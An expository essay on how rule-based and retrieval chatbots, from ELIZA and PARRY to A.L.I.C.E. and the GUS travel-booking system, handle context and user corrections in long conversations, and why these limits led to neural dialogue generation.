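# Why rule-based and retrieval chatbots fail in long, open-domain conversation, and how this led to neural dialogue generation

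## Three ways to produce a reply, and what long conversation requires

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or by voice. ELIZA, the first famous one, appeared in 1966 and imitated a psychotherapist by turning a patient's statements back into questions. Over the following decades, chatbot builders settled on two methods: writing rules for replies, and reusing replies from collected real conversations. Both methods produced usable programs for narrow jobs but handled long, open-ended conversation badly. Around 2015, researchers began training neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples, to compose replies of their own. Part of the reason, according to the abstract of *A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015), was that earlier approaches were often limited to one subject and needed hand-written rules. The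 large language models behind ChatGPT and its competitors also compose their replies, at a much larger scale.

A conversation consists of turns, each a single contribution by one party. The textbook chapter *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2021) includes part of a phone call between a client and a travel agent. The extract has twenty turns, ranging from one word to several sentences. The context of a reply is the earlier turns it may depend on, which can be just the previous turn or the entire call.

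### A reply as a function of the context

Every chatbot takes in the user's latest turn, plus some amount of context, and puts out a reply. Apart from some deliberate randomness it is a function in the mathematical sense, and chatbots differ in how they compute it. Huang, Zhu and Gao (2020), in *Challenges in Building Intelligent Open-domain Dialog Systems*, cover two of the three main methods with one formula, which in words comes to this:

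reply = the Y in Ω with the highest P(Y | X, C)

Here X is the user's latest turn, C is the context, Ω is the set of candidate replies, and P is a scoring function learned from recorded conversations. The score can depend on every earlier turn if C contains them all. If C is empty, the program chooses a reply based only on the latest turn, however long the conversation has run.

For a retrieval chatbot, Ω is a set of replies that people wrote to each other. In a simple version, the program finds the stored turn most like the user's and returns the reply that followed it. The replies are grammatical because humans wrote them, and the owner can filter out offensive ones in advance.

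For a generative model, Ω is every possible string of words. Vinyals and Le gave one of their models a vocabulary of 100,000 words, which allows 10<sup>50</sup> different ten-word replies, too many for any computer to score. A generative model therefore builds its reply one word at a time, scoring each possible next word against the context and the words it has already chosen. Vinyals and Le used a sequence-to-sequence model, a neural network that reads one string of words and produces another.

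The formula does not cover rule-based chatbots, because they need no learned score. A person writes the patterns and pairs each with a reply template. *Recent advances in conversational NLP* (Mnasri, 2019) gives a simple example: if the user writes "Hello", "Good morning" or "Hi", the chatbot answers "Hello". Better templates copy some of the user's words into the reply. When several patterns match, the program uses the one its author ranked highest, and when none match, it gives a stock reply.

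### One exchange, three mechanisms

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Canberra". The user then asks "How far is it from Sydney?" and, after the chatbot replies, writes "No, I meant from Melbourne." To respond sensibly, the chatbot must take Canberra from its own first answer and the question of distance from the follow-up, then use the correction to replace Sydney with Melbourne.

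Suppose the developer of a rule-based chatbot wrote one pattern for questions about capitals and another for "how far is … from …". The opening question matches the first pattern, and the template fetches Canberra from a list. The follow-up matches the second, but the first gap now holds the word "it", which has no entry in any table of distances. The developer can fix this by having the capitals rule save its answer in a variable and the distance rule use that variable in place of a pronoun. *Conversational Agents* (2022) explains that the standard markup language for such chatbots can store and recall variables. The user's correction needs another rule, which must detect "No, I meant", replace Sydney rather than Canberra with Melbourne, and run the distance rule again. Without that rule, the user gets "I see" or "Please go on". Each of these fixes works, but only for the cases the developer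 foresaw.

A retrieval chatbot can answer the opening question without anyone having anticipated it, because plenty of people have asked it and somebody has answered. But if the program searches with the latest turn alone, "How far is it from Sydney?" will match other people's questions about other places. It might reply "About two hours on the train", which is fluent and plausible but wrong, because someone wrote it about the Blue Mountains. Adding the earlier turns to the search helps, since stored conversations about Canberra now rank higher. But after the correction from Sydney to Melbourne, the search text contains both names, and a score that counts shared words gives credit for either because it doesn't account for the correction.

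A generative model can read the whole exchange as one string and continue it. Its training examples contain many pronouns and corrections, so it can learn that "it" usually refers to something mentioned earlier and that "I meant" usually introduces a correction. It can then produce a sentence about Canberra and Melbourne that nobody stored in advance. But it can just as easily produce a fluent sentence that gives the wrong distance or is still about Sydney, because it only computes which word is likely to come next. Vinyals and Le listed a lack of consistency among their model's common failures.

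### Any topic or one topic

In open-domain conversation, the user may raise any topic and then drop it. *Open-domain Dialogue Generation* (Kann, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of talk that shifts from movies to politics to sports. A restricted domain confines the conversation to one task or subject, such as train times, which makes success much easier to define. Huang and colleagues point out that a ticket-booking program can aim to get the necessary details in as few turns as possible. An open-domain chatbot has to keep a person engaged over the long term, and there are too many ways of doing that to define a clear target.

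A chatbot's method of producing replies doesn't determine whether its domain is open or restricted. A.L.I.C.E., a chatbot of the 1990s, used hand-written rules and would talk about anything. In *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E.*, Wallace counts roughly 41,000 pairs of pattern and template in it, and contrasts it with programs built to discuss a single subject, such as moon rocks or Star Trek. Vinyals and Le trained the same kind of generative model on an IT helpdesk's chat logs for a restricted domain and, separately, on film subtitles for an open one. Mnasri describes a customer service program that uses retrieval in a restricted domain, with one part matching shoppers' questions to a list of frequently asked ones. "Open-domain" describes what the user may bring up, not how good the answers are. Huang and colleagues judge that ELIZA and A.L.I.C.E. worked well only in constrained settings.

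Surveys also apply the names of these mechanisms inconsistently. Vinyals and Le call Cleverbot, which has chatted with visitors to its website since 1997, rule-based, as does *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), a Stanford dissertation. Mnasri puts it among the first retrieval chatbots, and *A Hybrid Architecture for Multi-Party Conversational Systems* (2017) classes it as "data-oriented" rather than rule-oriented. Mnasri's label fits best. According to Live Science's *How the Cleverbot Computer Chats Like a Human*, the program stored some 65 million conversations and answered by finding what a human had typed in reply to something similar, taking into account words from earlier in the current conversation. Vinyals and Le chose Cleverbot as the rule-based rival for their neural model, so their comparison is evidence about retrieval more than about rules.

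Unusually, Kann and colleagues count the early chatbots ELIZA and A.L.I.C.E. as generative, presumably because a template that copies in the user's words can produce a sentence nobody has stored. By that standard, almost any program with a fill-in-the-blank template is generative. A more useful distinction is whether the reply comes from a rule a person wrote, a set of stored replies, or a word-by-word computation.

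### What a long conversation demands

Open-domain chat tends to run long. *Deep Learning for Dialogue Systems* (Yan, Li and Yu, 2022) estimates that task conversations last no more than a few dozen turns and ordinary chats last over a hundred. These figures are rough, but they explain why Yan, Li and Yu treat long-range context as a central problem for chat.

Wallace's experience with A.L.I.C.E. suggested to him that most casual conversation is "stateless", meaning that each reply depends only on the latest turn, or occasionally on the one before it as well. He made an exception for highly structured settings such as courtrooms and classrooms. If he was right, the length of a casual conversation would matter little. He was partly right, since a good deal of small talk is automatic. But his evidence came from people talking to a program that kept very little of what they told it, so they had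 little reason to refer back to earlier turns.

The travel agent's phone call, however, requires a memory of more than one turn. In the eleventh turn, the client chooses "the 5ish flight on the night before". The agent needs the list in the previous turn to identify the flight, and must remember the meeting the client mentioned eight turns earlier to understand "the night before". This is a task conversation, though, and conversation at a party might require less of the listener.

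Rule-based and retrieval chatbots repeatedly fail in three ways in long, open-domain conversations. Their replies become less relevant as the conversation lengthens, their structure does not adapt to what the user wants to do, and they mishandle corrections. In each case, the program either did not store information it needed or did not keep it up to date.

To stay relevant, a chatbot has to keep either the earlier turns or a summary of the people and things mentioned, the current topic, and its own claims so far. It has to update the summary after every turn, since "it" may mean Canberra now and a restaurant there five turns later. The chatbot also needs a way to select the earlier turns that matter for the present one, because unneeded turns harm retrieval models. According to Yan and colleagues, Yuan and others studied this harm in 2019 and in response built a model that selects the relevant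 turns before scoring candidate replies.

Rigid structure is easiest to see in programs that fix the order of the conversation. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in a later draft of *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems*, describe the most primitive systems as ones that ask a question and let the user do nothing else until they answer it. People do not talk like that. In the phone call, the agent is looking for a return flight on the 15th when the client interrupts to ask what day of the week that is. The agent says it is a Friday and then has to resume the search. A program in the agent's place must keep track of the unfinished search while it answers the question. It also needs a list of what it still has to find out, which it must update in whatever order the user supplies the answers.

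Writing all this out by hand quickly becomes a lot of work. One proposed alternative is *inference-driven* dialogue management, in which the program reasons from stored facts. *An Approach to Inference-Driven Dialogue Management within a Social Chatbot* (2021) motivates this method by noting that a scripted system needs a rule for each state of the conversation that it should handle. Jurafsky and Martin's sample form for booking a flight has six slots, the pieces of information that the system must collect, such as the departure city. A developer who scripts every combination of full and empty slots separately faces 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 states, not counting those in which the user asks a question or changes their mind. Retrieval chatbots don't follow a script, but they are limited by their stored replies. As Kann and colleagues note, they can say little about topics that those replies do not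 cover, and remembering the user's new topic perfectly would not supply a reply about it.

Corrections are even harder. In a correction, the user tries to fix an earlier error, either their own or the chatbot's. Linguists call this repair, a term that covers how speakers deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. To handle a correction, the chatbot needs the current value of everything it has gathered, and it must detect that the turn is a correction, identify which value the user is changing, and replace it. It must then redo whatever depended on the old value and leave the rest unchanged.

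The words may not make any of this obvious. When the client learns that the 15th is a Friday, they say they would consider staying until Sunday, without signaling a correction with "no" or "I meant". The agent has to infer that the return date has probably moved to the 17th, drop the two flights already found for the 15th, and keep the outbound flight on the 11th.

Restricted-domain systems do this job with a dialogue-state tracker, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as holding all the user's requirements so far, not only those in the latest sentence. *A Survey on Dialogue Systems* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) similarly defines the dialogue state as a representation of the whole session up to the present. A tracker suits flights and restaurants because the designers can list in advance what to track. Nobody can list everything that might need tracking in open-domain talk, where a user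 may want to correct a date, a name, or an opinion that the chatbot wrongly took to be theirs. A chatbot that keeps only the past turns has to work out afresh, for every reply, which statements still hold.

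## Hand-written rules from ELIZA to A.L.I.C.E., 1964–2004

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 1964 and 1966. Users typed messages on a typewriter connected to an IBM 7094, a computer that about thirty people could share, and the machine typed its replies. They could not use question marks, because the operating system treated one as a command to delete the line. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explained the program in enough detail for other people to copy it, and they did so hundreds of times. Researchers who run Turing tests on large language models still use ELIZA as a baseline.

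The original ELIZA code was missing for half a century. In 2021 Jeff Shrager, who had written one of the best-known copies of the program, and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of the code among Weizenbaum's papers. Lane, Hay and colleagues (*ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025) then got it running on an emulated IBM 7094. The code in the printout slightly predates the published version and lacks some of its features, but it settles several points that Weizenbaum left vague or got wrong.

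ELIZA read its keywords, patterns and replies from a separate file, called the script, so the program itself contained almost no English. The famous psychotherapist was a script named DOCTOR, and Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) complain that people have confused it with the program for sixty years. The archive also holds scripts for teaching mathematics, discussing a poet's work about Belsen and parodying Nixon. Weizenbaum chose a therapist for his main demonstration because a therapist can keep a conversation going without showing any knowledge of the subject. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose.

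### How ELIZA built a reply

ELIZA scanned the user's message from left to right and looked up each word in the script's list of keywords. During the scan it also swapped first and second person, so that "my" became "your" and "you" became "I". This let it reuse parts of the message in its reply without any other grammatical processing.

Some keywords had a rank, and ELIZA used the highest-ranking one in the message. Weizenbaum's example was "I know everybody laughed at me", in which both "I" and "everybody" could be keywords. Without ranks, ELIZA would use "I" because it came first, and might reply "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum thought people who talk about "everybody" usually have someone specific in mind, so he gave that word the higher rank. ELIZA could then ask who in particular the user was thinking of.

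Each keyword had decomposition rules, patterns for cutting the message into numbered pieces. Each decomposition rule had its own list of reassembly rules, templates for building a reply from those pieces. A 0 in a pattern matches any number of words, and a number in a template is replaced by the piece with that number.

Weizenbaum's own example was "It seems that you hate me". To explain the idea he used the pattern (0 YOU 0 ME), which cuts the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me", and a template that puts the third piece after "What makes you think I". The script printed with his paper gets to a similar place by a slightly longer route:

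1. The scan finds nothing in "It seems that". It finds the keyword "you" and changes it to "I", then changes "me" to "you". The message is now "It seems that I hate you".
2. ELIZA tries the decomposition rules for "you" in order. The first requires "I remind you of" and the second requires "I are", which is what "you are" turns into after the swap. Neither matches.
3. The third rule, (0 I 0 YOU), matches. Piece 3 is "hate".
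4. The first template on that rule's list is "Why do you think I 3 you", so ELIZA prints "Why do you think I hate you".

If the user typed "It seems that you hate me" a second time, ELIZA used the next template on its list and replied, "You like to think I hate you – don't you". The third time, it replied, "What makes you think I hate you", which is the wording in Weizenbaum's explanation. After the last template, it returned to the top of the list. ELIZA never looked up the word "hate", so it would have used the same templates to answer "It seems that you garage me".

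In the published version, a keyword could reuse another's rules, as "how" did with "what", so they didn't have to be written twice. If the highest-ranked keyword produced no reply, a special rule could make ELIZA try the next one. When no keyword was left, ELIZA used a reserved entry, NONE, with four replies that suit almost any message, such as "Please go on" and "I am not sure I understand you fully".

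### What ELIZA kept from earlier turns

In the conversation Weizenbaum published, the user mentions a mother and then a father. Over several turns, ELIZA replies "Tell me more about your family", "Who else in your family takes care of you", "Your father" and "What else comes to mind when you think of your father". These are the script's four templates for "my" followed by a family word, in their printed order. ELIZA kept a counter for each list of templates and used it to choose the next one, but a reader can mistake the result for an attentive therapist moving from the general to the particular.

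ELIZA had only one mechanism for reusing the user's words from earlier messages. The script tied a reserved entry, MEMORY, to the keyword "my", on the theory that people say "my" about things that matter to them. Whenever "my" was the highest-ranking keyword in a message, ELIZA built an extra remark from that message and added it to the end of a queue. It printed the oldest remark in the queue later, when a message contained no keyword.

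A stored remark produced the best line in ELIZA's published conversation. In the third turn, the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." ELIZA drops "Well", finds the keyword "my" and prints "Your boyfriend made you come here". It also uses the sentence to build a second remark, which it stores for later. Eleven more messages follow, about depression, the user's parents and the therapist's manner. Then the user types only "Bullies." That isn't a keyword, so ELIZA prints the stored remark, "Does that have anything to do with the fact that your boyfriend made you ...". For a moment, the program appears to have connected a bullying father with a bullying boyfriend.

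Weizenbaum wrote that ELIZA recalled a memory when "a certain counting mechanism" was in a particular state, and that it chose the template for a memory at random. In *A Certain Counting Mechanism*, Hay describes his disappointment at this, since it meant that nobody could be sure of reproducing an original conversation. The recovered code shows that ELIZA actually computed the choice of template from the last word of the message, so a message ending in "here" always got the same one. The counting mechanism was a number that went up by one with each message, from 1 to 4 and then back to 1, and ELIZA could recall a memory only when it was at 4.

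ELIZA's count starts at 1, moves to 2 with the first message and returns to 1 after 4, so it reaches 4 at the third, seventh, eleventh and fifteenth messages. "Bullies" is the fifteenth. If the user had typed it one turn earlier or later, ELIZA would have replied "I am not sure I understand you fully". By the fifteenth message, the queue held two remarks about the mother, two about the father and one about the boyfriend. ELIZA returned the one about the boyfriend because it had been stored first, and the reader supplied the connection with bullying.

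Marino and Berry (2024), in *Reading ELIZA*, think Weizenbaum did not invent the published conversation, although they found his handwritten edits on copies of it. They think he used the transcript to improve the program. Tests of the restored program support this view. Lane and colleagues ran it with the published script and got the famous replies everywhere except in two places, which both needed features that this earlier version lacked. The restored program also crashes if the user types a number, as in "you are 999 today".

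### "No, I meant my sister"

Suppose a user has been talking about a brother and types "No, I meant my sister." ELIZA immediately finds "no", an unranked keyword in the printed script, and then reaches the comma, which it treats as the end of a phrase. At a comma or full stop, ELIZA deletes everything after the mark if it has already found a keyword. Otherwise, it deletes everything before the mark and carries on. This rule removed "Well" from the message about the boyfriend, and here it removes "I meant my sister". The only pattern for "no" matches any text, and ELIZA replies "Are you saying 'no' just to be negative".

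The word "my" outranks "no", but ELIZA deletes "my" before scanning that far. It therefore doesn't add the remark about the sister to its memory queue either.

Other wordings get replies that sound attentive. If the user leaves out the comma, ELIZA selects "my" as the keyword and replies, "Tell me more about your family". "Actually, I meant my sister" gets the same reply, because "actually" isn't a keyword and ELIZA discards it. But ELIZA has not replaced the brother with the sister, because it keeps no record of whom the conversation is about. Any remark about the brother stays in the queue, where the program cannot edit or withdraw it, and might be printed ten turns later.

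The recovered code shows that ELIZA handles one common wording worse than the paper indicated. Weizenbaum listed commas and full stops as the marks that end a phrase, but the code treats the word "but" the same way, and Marino and Berry found that the published conversation could not have been produced without this rule. If a user types "Not my brother but my sister", ELIZA finds "my", reaches "but" and deletes the rest. It loses the sister, whom the user meant, and queues a remark about the brother for later.

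ELIZA's users could correct its rules during a conversation. Typing a plus sign switched the program to a teaching mode, with commands to add a rule, replace a template or change a keyword's rank. Weizenbaum named the program after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a duchess, yet he barely mentioned this mode in print. When Lane and colleagues tried it, they added a rule for "hi" and typed "hi to all my friends", but "my" had the higher rank, so ELIZA replied "Your friends". They raised the rank of "hi" to 9, returned to the conversation, and got the reply they had written. Repairing the rules this way required programming skill, and users had no equivalent command to correct a misinterpretation of what they meant.

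### Weizenbaum's diagnosis

Weizenbaum acknowledged in his 1966 paper that ELIZA discarded every message except the few it put in its memory queue. He thought a real test of understanding was whether a listener could draw valid conclusions from what they heard, and a program can't draw conclusions from messages it hasn't stored. If a user said he was unmarried and later mentioned his wife, a better ELIZA ought to infer that he was widowed or divorced, or else confused. Weizenbaum thought conversations with such a program would often turn into arguments.

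A year later, Weizenbaum reprinted the conversation about the boyfriend in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* and wrote that any continuity readers saw in it was "entirely illusionary", except in the last reply. He said the other replies each answered only the message just before them. This is true of their content, but the counters made their wording also depend on how often a rule had fired.

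Weizenbaum attributed part of the illusion that ELIZA understood people to its users, because people make generous assumptions about a conversation partner and will explain away many odd replies before giving up. His secretary had watched him build the program and knew what it was, but after typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room.

The program's purpose was also to blame. Weizenbaum had designed DOCTOR to keep the conversation going even if that meant concealing its misunderstandings. People do this too, out of politeness, but he argued that a program could not do it as a general policy, because a listener who hides confusion never gets the information that would clear it up. A useful program therefore has to reveal what it doesn't understand.

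*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that Weizenbaum was always interested in misunderstanding and intended ELIZA as a platform for experiments on how people interpret a machine. The best evidence is a signed outline in the archive for a paper he never published. In it, Weizenbaum observes that people in a conversation can feel understood when the other party has grasped only a fragment, and he plans experiments, which he never ran, on how speakers correct a conversation that has gone wrong. If Shrager is right, the first chatbot's author had made this correction problem central to his research, but the fame of the therapist script drew attention away from it.

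### Three remedies and what they cost

Weizenbaum described the context of a conversation as a tree, which starts from a broad setting and branches into topics and subtopics. Cocktail party chatter runs in a straight line from one subject to the next. Two physicists trying to understand an experiment keep returning to an earlier question and starting a new branch from it, and they know they have finished when they are back at the question they began with. A program that has access only to the latest message can manage cocktail party chatter, but it can't return to an earlier question as the physicists do.

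His first remedy was to let a successful match set up a *subcontext*, a set of extra rules that applied to what the user was likely to say next. In his example, ELIZA interprets the word "maybe" in two different ways. The user says "Because you are so stubborn", and ELIZA asks "Is that the real reason". When the user answers "Maybe", the program treats it as a no and asks for a better reason. A few turns later, ELIZA suggests that the user's headache has a psychological cause. "Maybe" now counts as a yes, and the program moves on to whether coming to therapy might help. In the original version, "maybe" always led to the same list of replies about uncertainty.

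This is progress, because the meaning of a reply now depends on an earlier turn. But Weizenbaum had to decide in advance what "maybe" would mean in each subcontext. Someone had to do the same for "sometimes", "not really" and "I suppose so", and repeat the work for each new topic.

The second remedy was to spread the work over several scripts. A new version of ELIZA, which replaced the first, could hold three scripts in memory at once and fetch others from disk. Weizenbaum imagined a hospital in which one script interviewed a new patient and passed them to a specialist script. "Tone" would mean muscle tone in the internist's script and a sound in the ear specialist's. Specialists could write short scripts about their own fields, and a script that couldn't handle a conversation could hand it back with an explanation. The arrangement resembles his tree, and it suits a hospital, where somebody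 can list the departments, but it doesn't help when a patient wants to talk about an unrelated subject such as football. Berry and colleagues have not found the code for this later system, so nobody can test how well it worked.

His third and most ambitious remedy was a script that did arithmetic and indicated when it lacked information. The user tells it how to compute the areas of a circle, a sphere and a square, says that a ball has a radius of 10, and asks for the ball's area. The program has not been told what a ball is, so it replies that treating the ball as a circle would be consistent with what it has so far, and asks whether to go on. When the user types "no", it proposes a sphere. The user types "yes", and it prints the area.

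The correction works. The program states its guess, the user rejects it, and the program replaces it without changing anything else. It also keeps the answer, so when the user later asks for the ball's diameter, the program gives it without asking any further questions. When the user switches to German for one question and makes a mistake in the grammar the script requires, the program replies, "I didn't understand you". The user apologises, rephrases the question and gets the right number.

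This limited the range of topics. The script had about a dozen keywords, all related to defining and computing things. Weizenbaum pointed out that it could not handle "Let me try to define what the call of the sea means", even though the sentence contains five of them, whereas DOCTOR might have produced some reply. The program could produce a sensible question about the ball because the ball could have only three shapes. He concluded that a program able to understand language in general was out of reach for now, but that one with a fixed, reasonably broad setting was practical.

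### PARRY

In the early 1970s, Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who had worked with Weizenbaum, built PARRY, a chatbot that imitated a patient with paranoia. It kept running levels of fear, anger and mistrust, which rose when the user's message touched on a sensitive subject and fell in calmer stretches. The same question could therefore get a civil answer early in the interview and a hostile one after an insult. Shrager quotes Colby's account of a version that first turned the user's words into a tree and then looked up a meaning for the tree, which is more analysis than ELIZA did.

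PARRY's replies depended on the whole conversation, but only through three numbers. These were enough to record that the interview had gone badly, but not to store a fact such as the user having a sister. Making the character a suspicious man also helped, as making ELIZA a therapist had, because people would expect such a man to change the subject.

### A.L.I.C.E. and its categories

Richard Wallace, inspired by ELIZA, began A.L.I.C.E. (the Artificial Linguistic Internet Computer Entity) in 1995. He accepted that it used the same stimulus-and-response approach as ELIZA, but he built it on a larger scale. The web made this possible because thousands of strangers could talk to the program and leave a record of what people say to chatbots. A.L.I.C.E. was still in use in 2017 as one component of a system that combined many chatbots.

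The rules are in AIML, the Artificial Intelligence Markup Language, which Wallace and a community of volunteers developed between 1995 and 2000, according to *A chatbot system as a tool to animate a corpus*. Its basic unit is the *category*, a pattern with a template for the reply. A category might pair the pattern WHAT IS YOUR NAME with the template "My name is Alice." Four devices let a category do more than match one fixed sentence:

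- **Wildcards.** The symbols * and _ each stand for one or more words, so MY SISTER * matches any sentence that starts with "My sister" and goes on. The program tries an exact word before *, which makes * a fallback.
- ***srai*.** A template can rewrite the user's message and send it back through the matcher. "Could you tell me what a penguin is" becomes WHAT IS A PENGUIN, and the author only has to write the answer once.
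- ***that*.** A category can require a particular previous reply from the chatbot. "Yes" after "Do you like movies?" can lead to a question about favourite films, and "Yes" after "Do you have a pet?" to a question about the pet.
- ***topic*.** A template can set a current topic, and the program then prefers categories that belong to it when several match the message equally well.

The *that* device resembles Weizenbaum's subcontext for "maybe", but volunteers without his programming skills could use it. It depends only on the program's previous reply. A topic can last for more of the conversation, but it stores only a label.

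In *History of Alice*, Wallace compares A.L.I.C.E.'s 40,000-odd categories with about 200 for ELIZA. He must have been counting ELIZA's individual replies or something like them, since Weizenbaum said his largest keyword dictionary had about 50 words. In 2002 Wallace told Slashdot that almost everything people said to A.L.I.C.E. fell into about 45,000 categories. Others later built versions with over a million categories.

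About 40,000 categories could cover most of what users typed to A.L.I.C.E. because their messages varied so little. The psychologist Steven Pinker had estimated that a speaker has about ten choices for each successive word, which gives 10<sup>20</sup> sentences of twenty words. Wallace replied that the messages in his logs varied far less. About 2,000 words accounted for 95% of the first words that users typed, and each first word had on average just under two common successors. That makes roughly 4,000 usual ways to begin a message, and the choices narrowed further with each word after that. An author can soon cover most of the traffic by reading the logs, finding the most common messages that only a wildcard caught, and writing a specific category for each.

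The argument is sound for single messages, and it was a real discovery about how people talk to chatbots. But "falls into a category" is a weak standard, because a category whose pattern is a lone * matches every message. Even "yes", which is among the easiest messages to match, is among the hardest to answer because the right reply depends on what came before. Wallace measured how often people repeat each other's opening words. A long conversation also depends on how often they repeat each other's *sequences* of turns, which can't be worked out from the frequencies of single messages.

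A.L.I.C.E. won the Loebner Prize in 2000, 2001 and 2004. In this yearly Turing test, judges exchanged typed messages with programs and with people, and the prize went to the most humanlike program, which did not have to fool the judges. The three wins are therefore good evidence that A.L.I.C.E. was among the best chatbots of its day, but little evidence of how well it could converse. Even casual users could often notice within a short conversation that its replies were mechanical. Wallace said in 2001 that the program's content came from an effort to make dialogues last as long as possible. DOCTOR had the same aim, and a chatbot can achieve it without understanding what users say.

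### How many rules would be enough

If a rule-based chatbot recognises 1,000 different messages and each reply depends only on the latest one, its author has to write 1,000 rules. If each reply also depends on one earlier turn, there are 1,000 × 1,000 combinations, or a million. With two earlier turns there are a billion. In general, *N* patterns and *k* earlier turns give *N*<sup>*k*+1</sup> combinations.

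At one rule a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, the first version would take two or three days to write, the second about eight years, and the third over eight thousand years. For A.L.I.C.E., with some 41,000 categories, accounting for a single earlier turn would mean about 1.7 billion combinations.

Nobody writes a rule for every combination, because most combinations never come up and many messages, such as "What is your name?", need the same answer wherever they appear. Suppose that only 50 of the 1,000 patterns, such as "yes", "why?" and "the second one", depend on context. This is essentially Wallace's bet that most casual talk is stateless. Accounting for one earlier turn then requires 50 × 1,000 = 50,000 rules for those patterns, which a community of volunteers could write. Accounting for two earlier turns still requires 50 million rules.

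Wildcards also reduce the number of rules automatically. An AIML category that doesn't specify *that* (the bot's previous reply) or *topic* matches after any reply and under any topic, so one rule covers a thousand combinations by treating them all the same. The author then adds exceptions for the cases where the differences matter, if they notice them.

Grouping is less drastic. The author sorts earlier turns into, say, 20 kinds, such as greetings, questions about family and complaints, and writes rules for each kind:

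| Earlier turns that the reply depends on | Every turn distinct | Earlier turns sorted into 20 groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One | 1 million | 20,000 |
| Two | 1 billion | 400,000 |
| Three | 1 trillion | 8 million |

Twenty thousand rules is half the number in A.L.I.C.E., but grouping questions discards the differences between them. If "Do you have a sister?" and "Is your father still alive?" both count as questions about family, then "No" gets the same reply after either. "Maybe you have a brother, then" would be painfully inappropriate after the second. Splitting the group fixes this case but increases the number of rules. Using *srai* to reduce many messages to one carries a similar risk. If a rule strips an opening "no" so that "No, I like dogs" can reuse the rule for "I like dogs", it also removes the sign that the user was correcting something.

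Reading the logs worked well for Wallace with single messages, but it becomes less useful as the context grows. If one message in 50 is "yes" and the chatbot asks a given question once in 500 turns, "yes" should follow that question about once in 25,000 turns, assuming the two are independent. If the context also includes an earlier turn that occurs once in 500, the rule writer may have to read about 12.5 million turns to see the combination once.

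Handling a correction takes more than matching the right combination of turns. An AIML category with the pattern NO I MEANT * could keep the word "sister", which ELIZA deleted, and its template could print "Oh, your sister" and store the word in a variable. But whoever writes the rule has to choose that variable in advance, and the right choice depends on whether the user is correcting whom they visited last weekend or who is ill. AIML's *that* element, which matches the bot's previous reply, may resolve this. If the mistake was three turns back, the matcher can use only a topic label, and "family" fits both cases.

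## Restricted-domain systems and user corrections, 1977–2006

A.L.I.C.E.'s rule writers had to guess which facts a user might want to correct. The designer of a booking system has an easier job, because the program needs only a few facts, such as two cities, a date and a time, and can ask for them.

In *Toward Conversational Human-Computer Interaction*, Allen, Byron and colleagues (2001) put *finite-state* systems among the simplest dialogue systems. A finite-state system follows a script of prompts. Each state has a question and a set of acceptable answers, and the user's answer determines the next state. Callers were already using such systems to dial long-distance numbers by voice, but Allen and colleagues thought the method worked only for the simplest tasks.

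Most spoken systems of the time used *frames* instead. A frame is a form with slots, each with a type, such as city or date, and a question for filling it. The program asks about an empty slot, fills every slot that the reply answers, and skips any questions already answered. When it has enough information, it searches a database and reports the result. These systems followed the model of GUS, a program for planning air trips that Daniel Bobrow and others published in 1977. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, credit GUS with founding the design that dominated commercial systems for over thirty years.

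Jurafsky and Martin also reprint a real conversation with GUS, which shows how much freedom a frame allows. When GUS asks where he wants to go, the client gives a date as well as a city, and GUS doesn't then ask for the date. When it asks what time he wants to leave, he says instead that he must be in San Diego before 10 am. GUS offers a flight that arrives at 9.15. He asks about the next one, is told it arrives at 10.00, and says "I'll take the first one", which GUS interprets correctly. The client gave his name as Dan Bobrow, one of GUS's developers, so he knew better than most people what the program could handle. Still, within its one subject, GUS in 1977 could use earlier turns in a way that ELIZA could not.

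### Changing the date

Bobrow never corrected anything in that conversation, but suppose he had. GUS has just confirmed his outward flight on Wednesday, May 28, and asks, "What date do you want to return on?" He answers, "Sorry, I need to fly out on the 27th."

A finite-state program at this point is in the state for return dates. If it accepts only a bare date, it rejects the sentence and repeats the question. If it searches the sentence for a date, the result is worse, because it finds one and books him to come home the day before he leaves. A frame-based program has a better chance, since a reply can fill a slot other than the one it asked about. But it still has to do the four jobs that any correction involves:

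1. **Notice the correction.** "Sorry" is a clue, though people also say "Sorry?" when they haven't heard the question.
2. **Find the item it concerns.** The words "fly out" point to the outward date, while the question was about the return.
3. **Replace the value.** The program has to overwrite a slot that is already full, and not treat the 27th as a second trip.
4. **Undo what followed from the old value.** It must cancel the Wednesday flight and search Tuesday's, but keep the client's name.

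The last job can be hard. The client wanted to arrive before 10 am. If that was because of a meeting on Wednesday morning, the limit no longer applies when he flies on Tuesday. The frame holds the time but not the reason for it, so the program can't tell whether the limit still applies and would have to ask him.

Designers also attached rules to slots, so correcting one value could require changing others. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, when the user names a destination, a rule enters the same city in a separate frame for booking a hotel. If the user later corrects the destination, the hotel's city should change too, unless the user chose it independently. To tell these cases apart, the program needs to store each value and its source.

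### How people repair a conversation

People constantly make and repair such errors. In 1977 the conversation analysts Emanuel Schegloff, Gail Jefferson and Harvey Sacks, who studied recorded talk closely, described when repair begins. Speakers who notice trouble in their own words usually start repairing it in the same turn or immediately after. If the listener starts the repair, for example by asking "Who?", they almost always do so in the next turn.

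The original speaker gets another chance to make a repair after the other person replies. Schegloff's *Third turn repair* calls the most common kind of later repair *third-position repair*. Suppose Ann asks, "Is the bank open?" and Ben says, "No, the path's flooded." Ann answers, "I mean the one with the money in it." She had no reason to correct anything until Ben's reply showed that he was thinking of a river.

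Schegloff's *Repair after Next Turn* describes correcting a misunderstanding after the other person has replied as the last defence that the structure of conversation provides against two people understanding it differently. This kind of repair depends on replies that show how the previous turn was understood. ELIZA's replies often concealed its misunderstandings, so users could not see what to correct.

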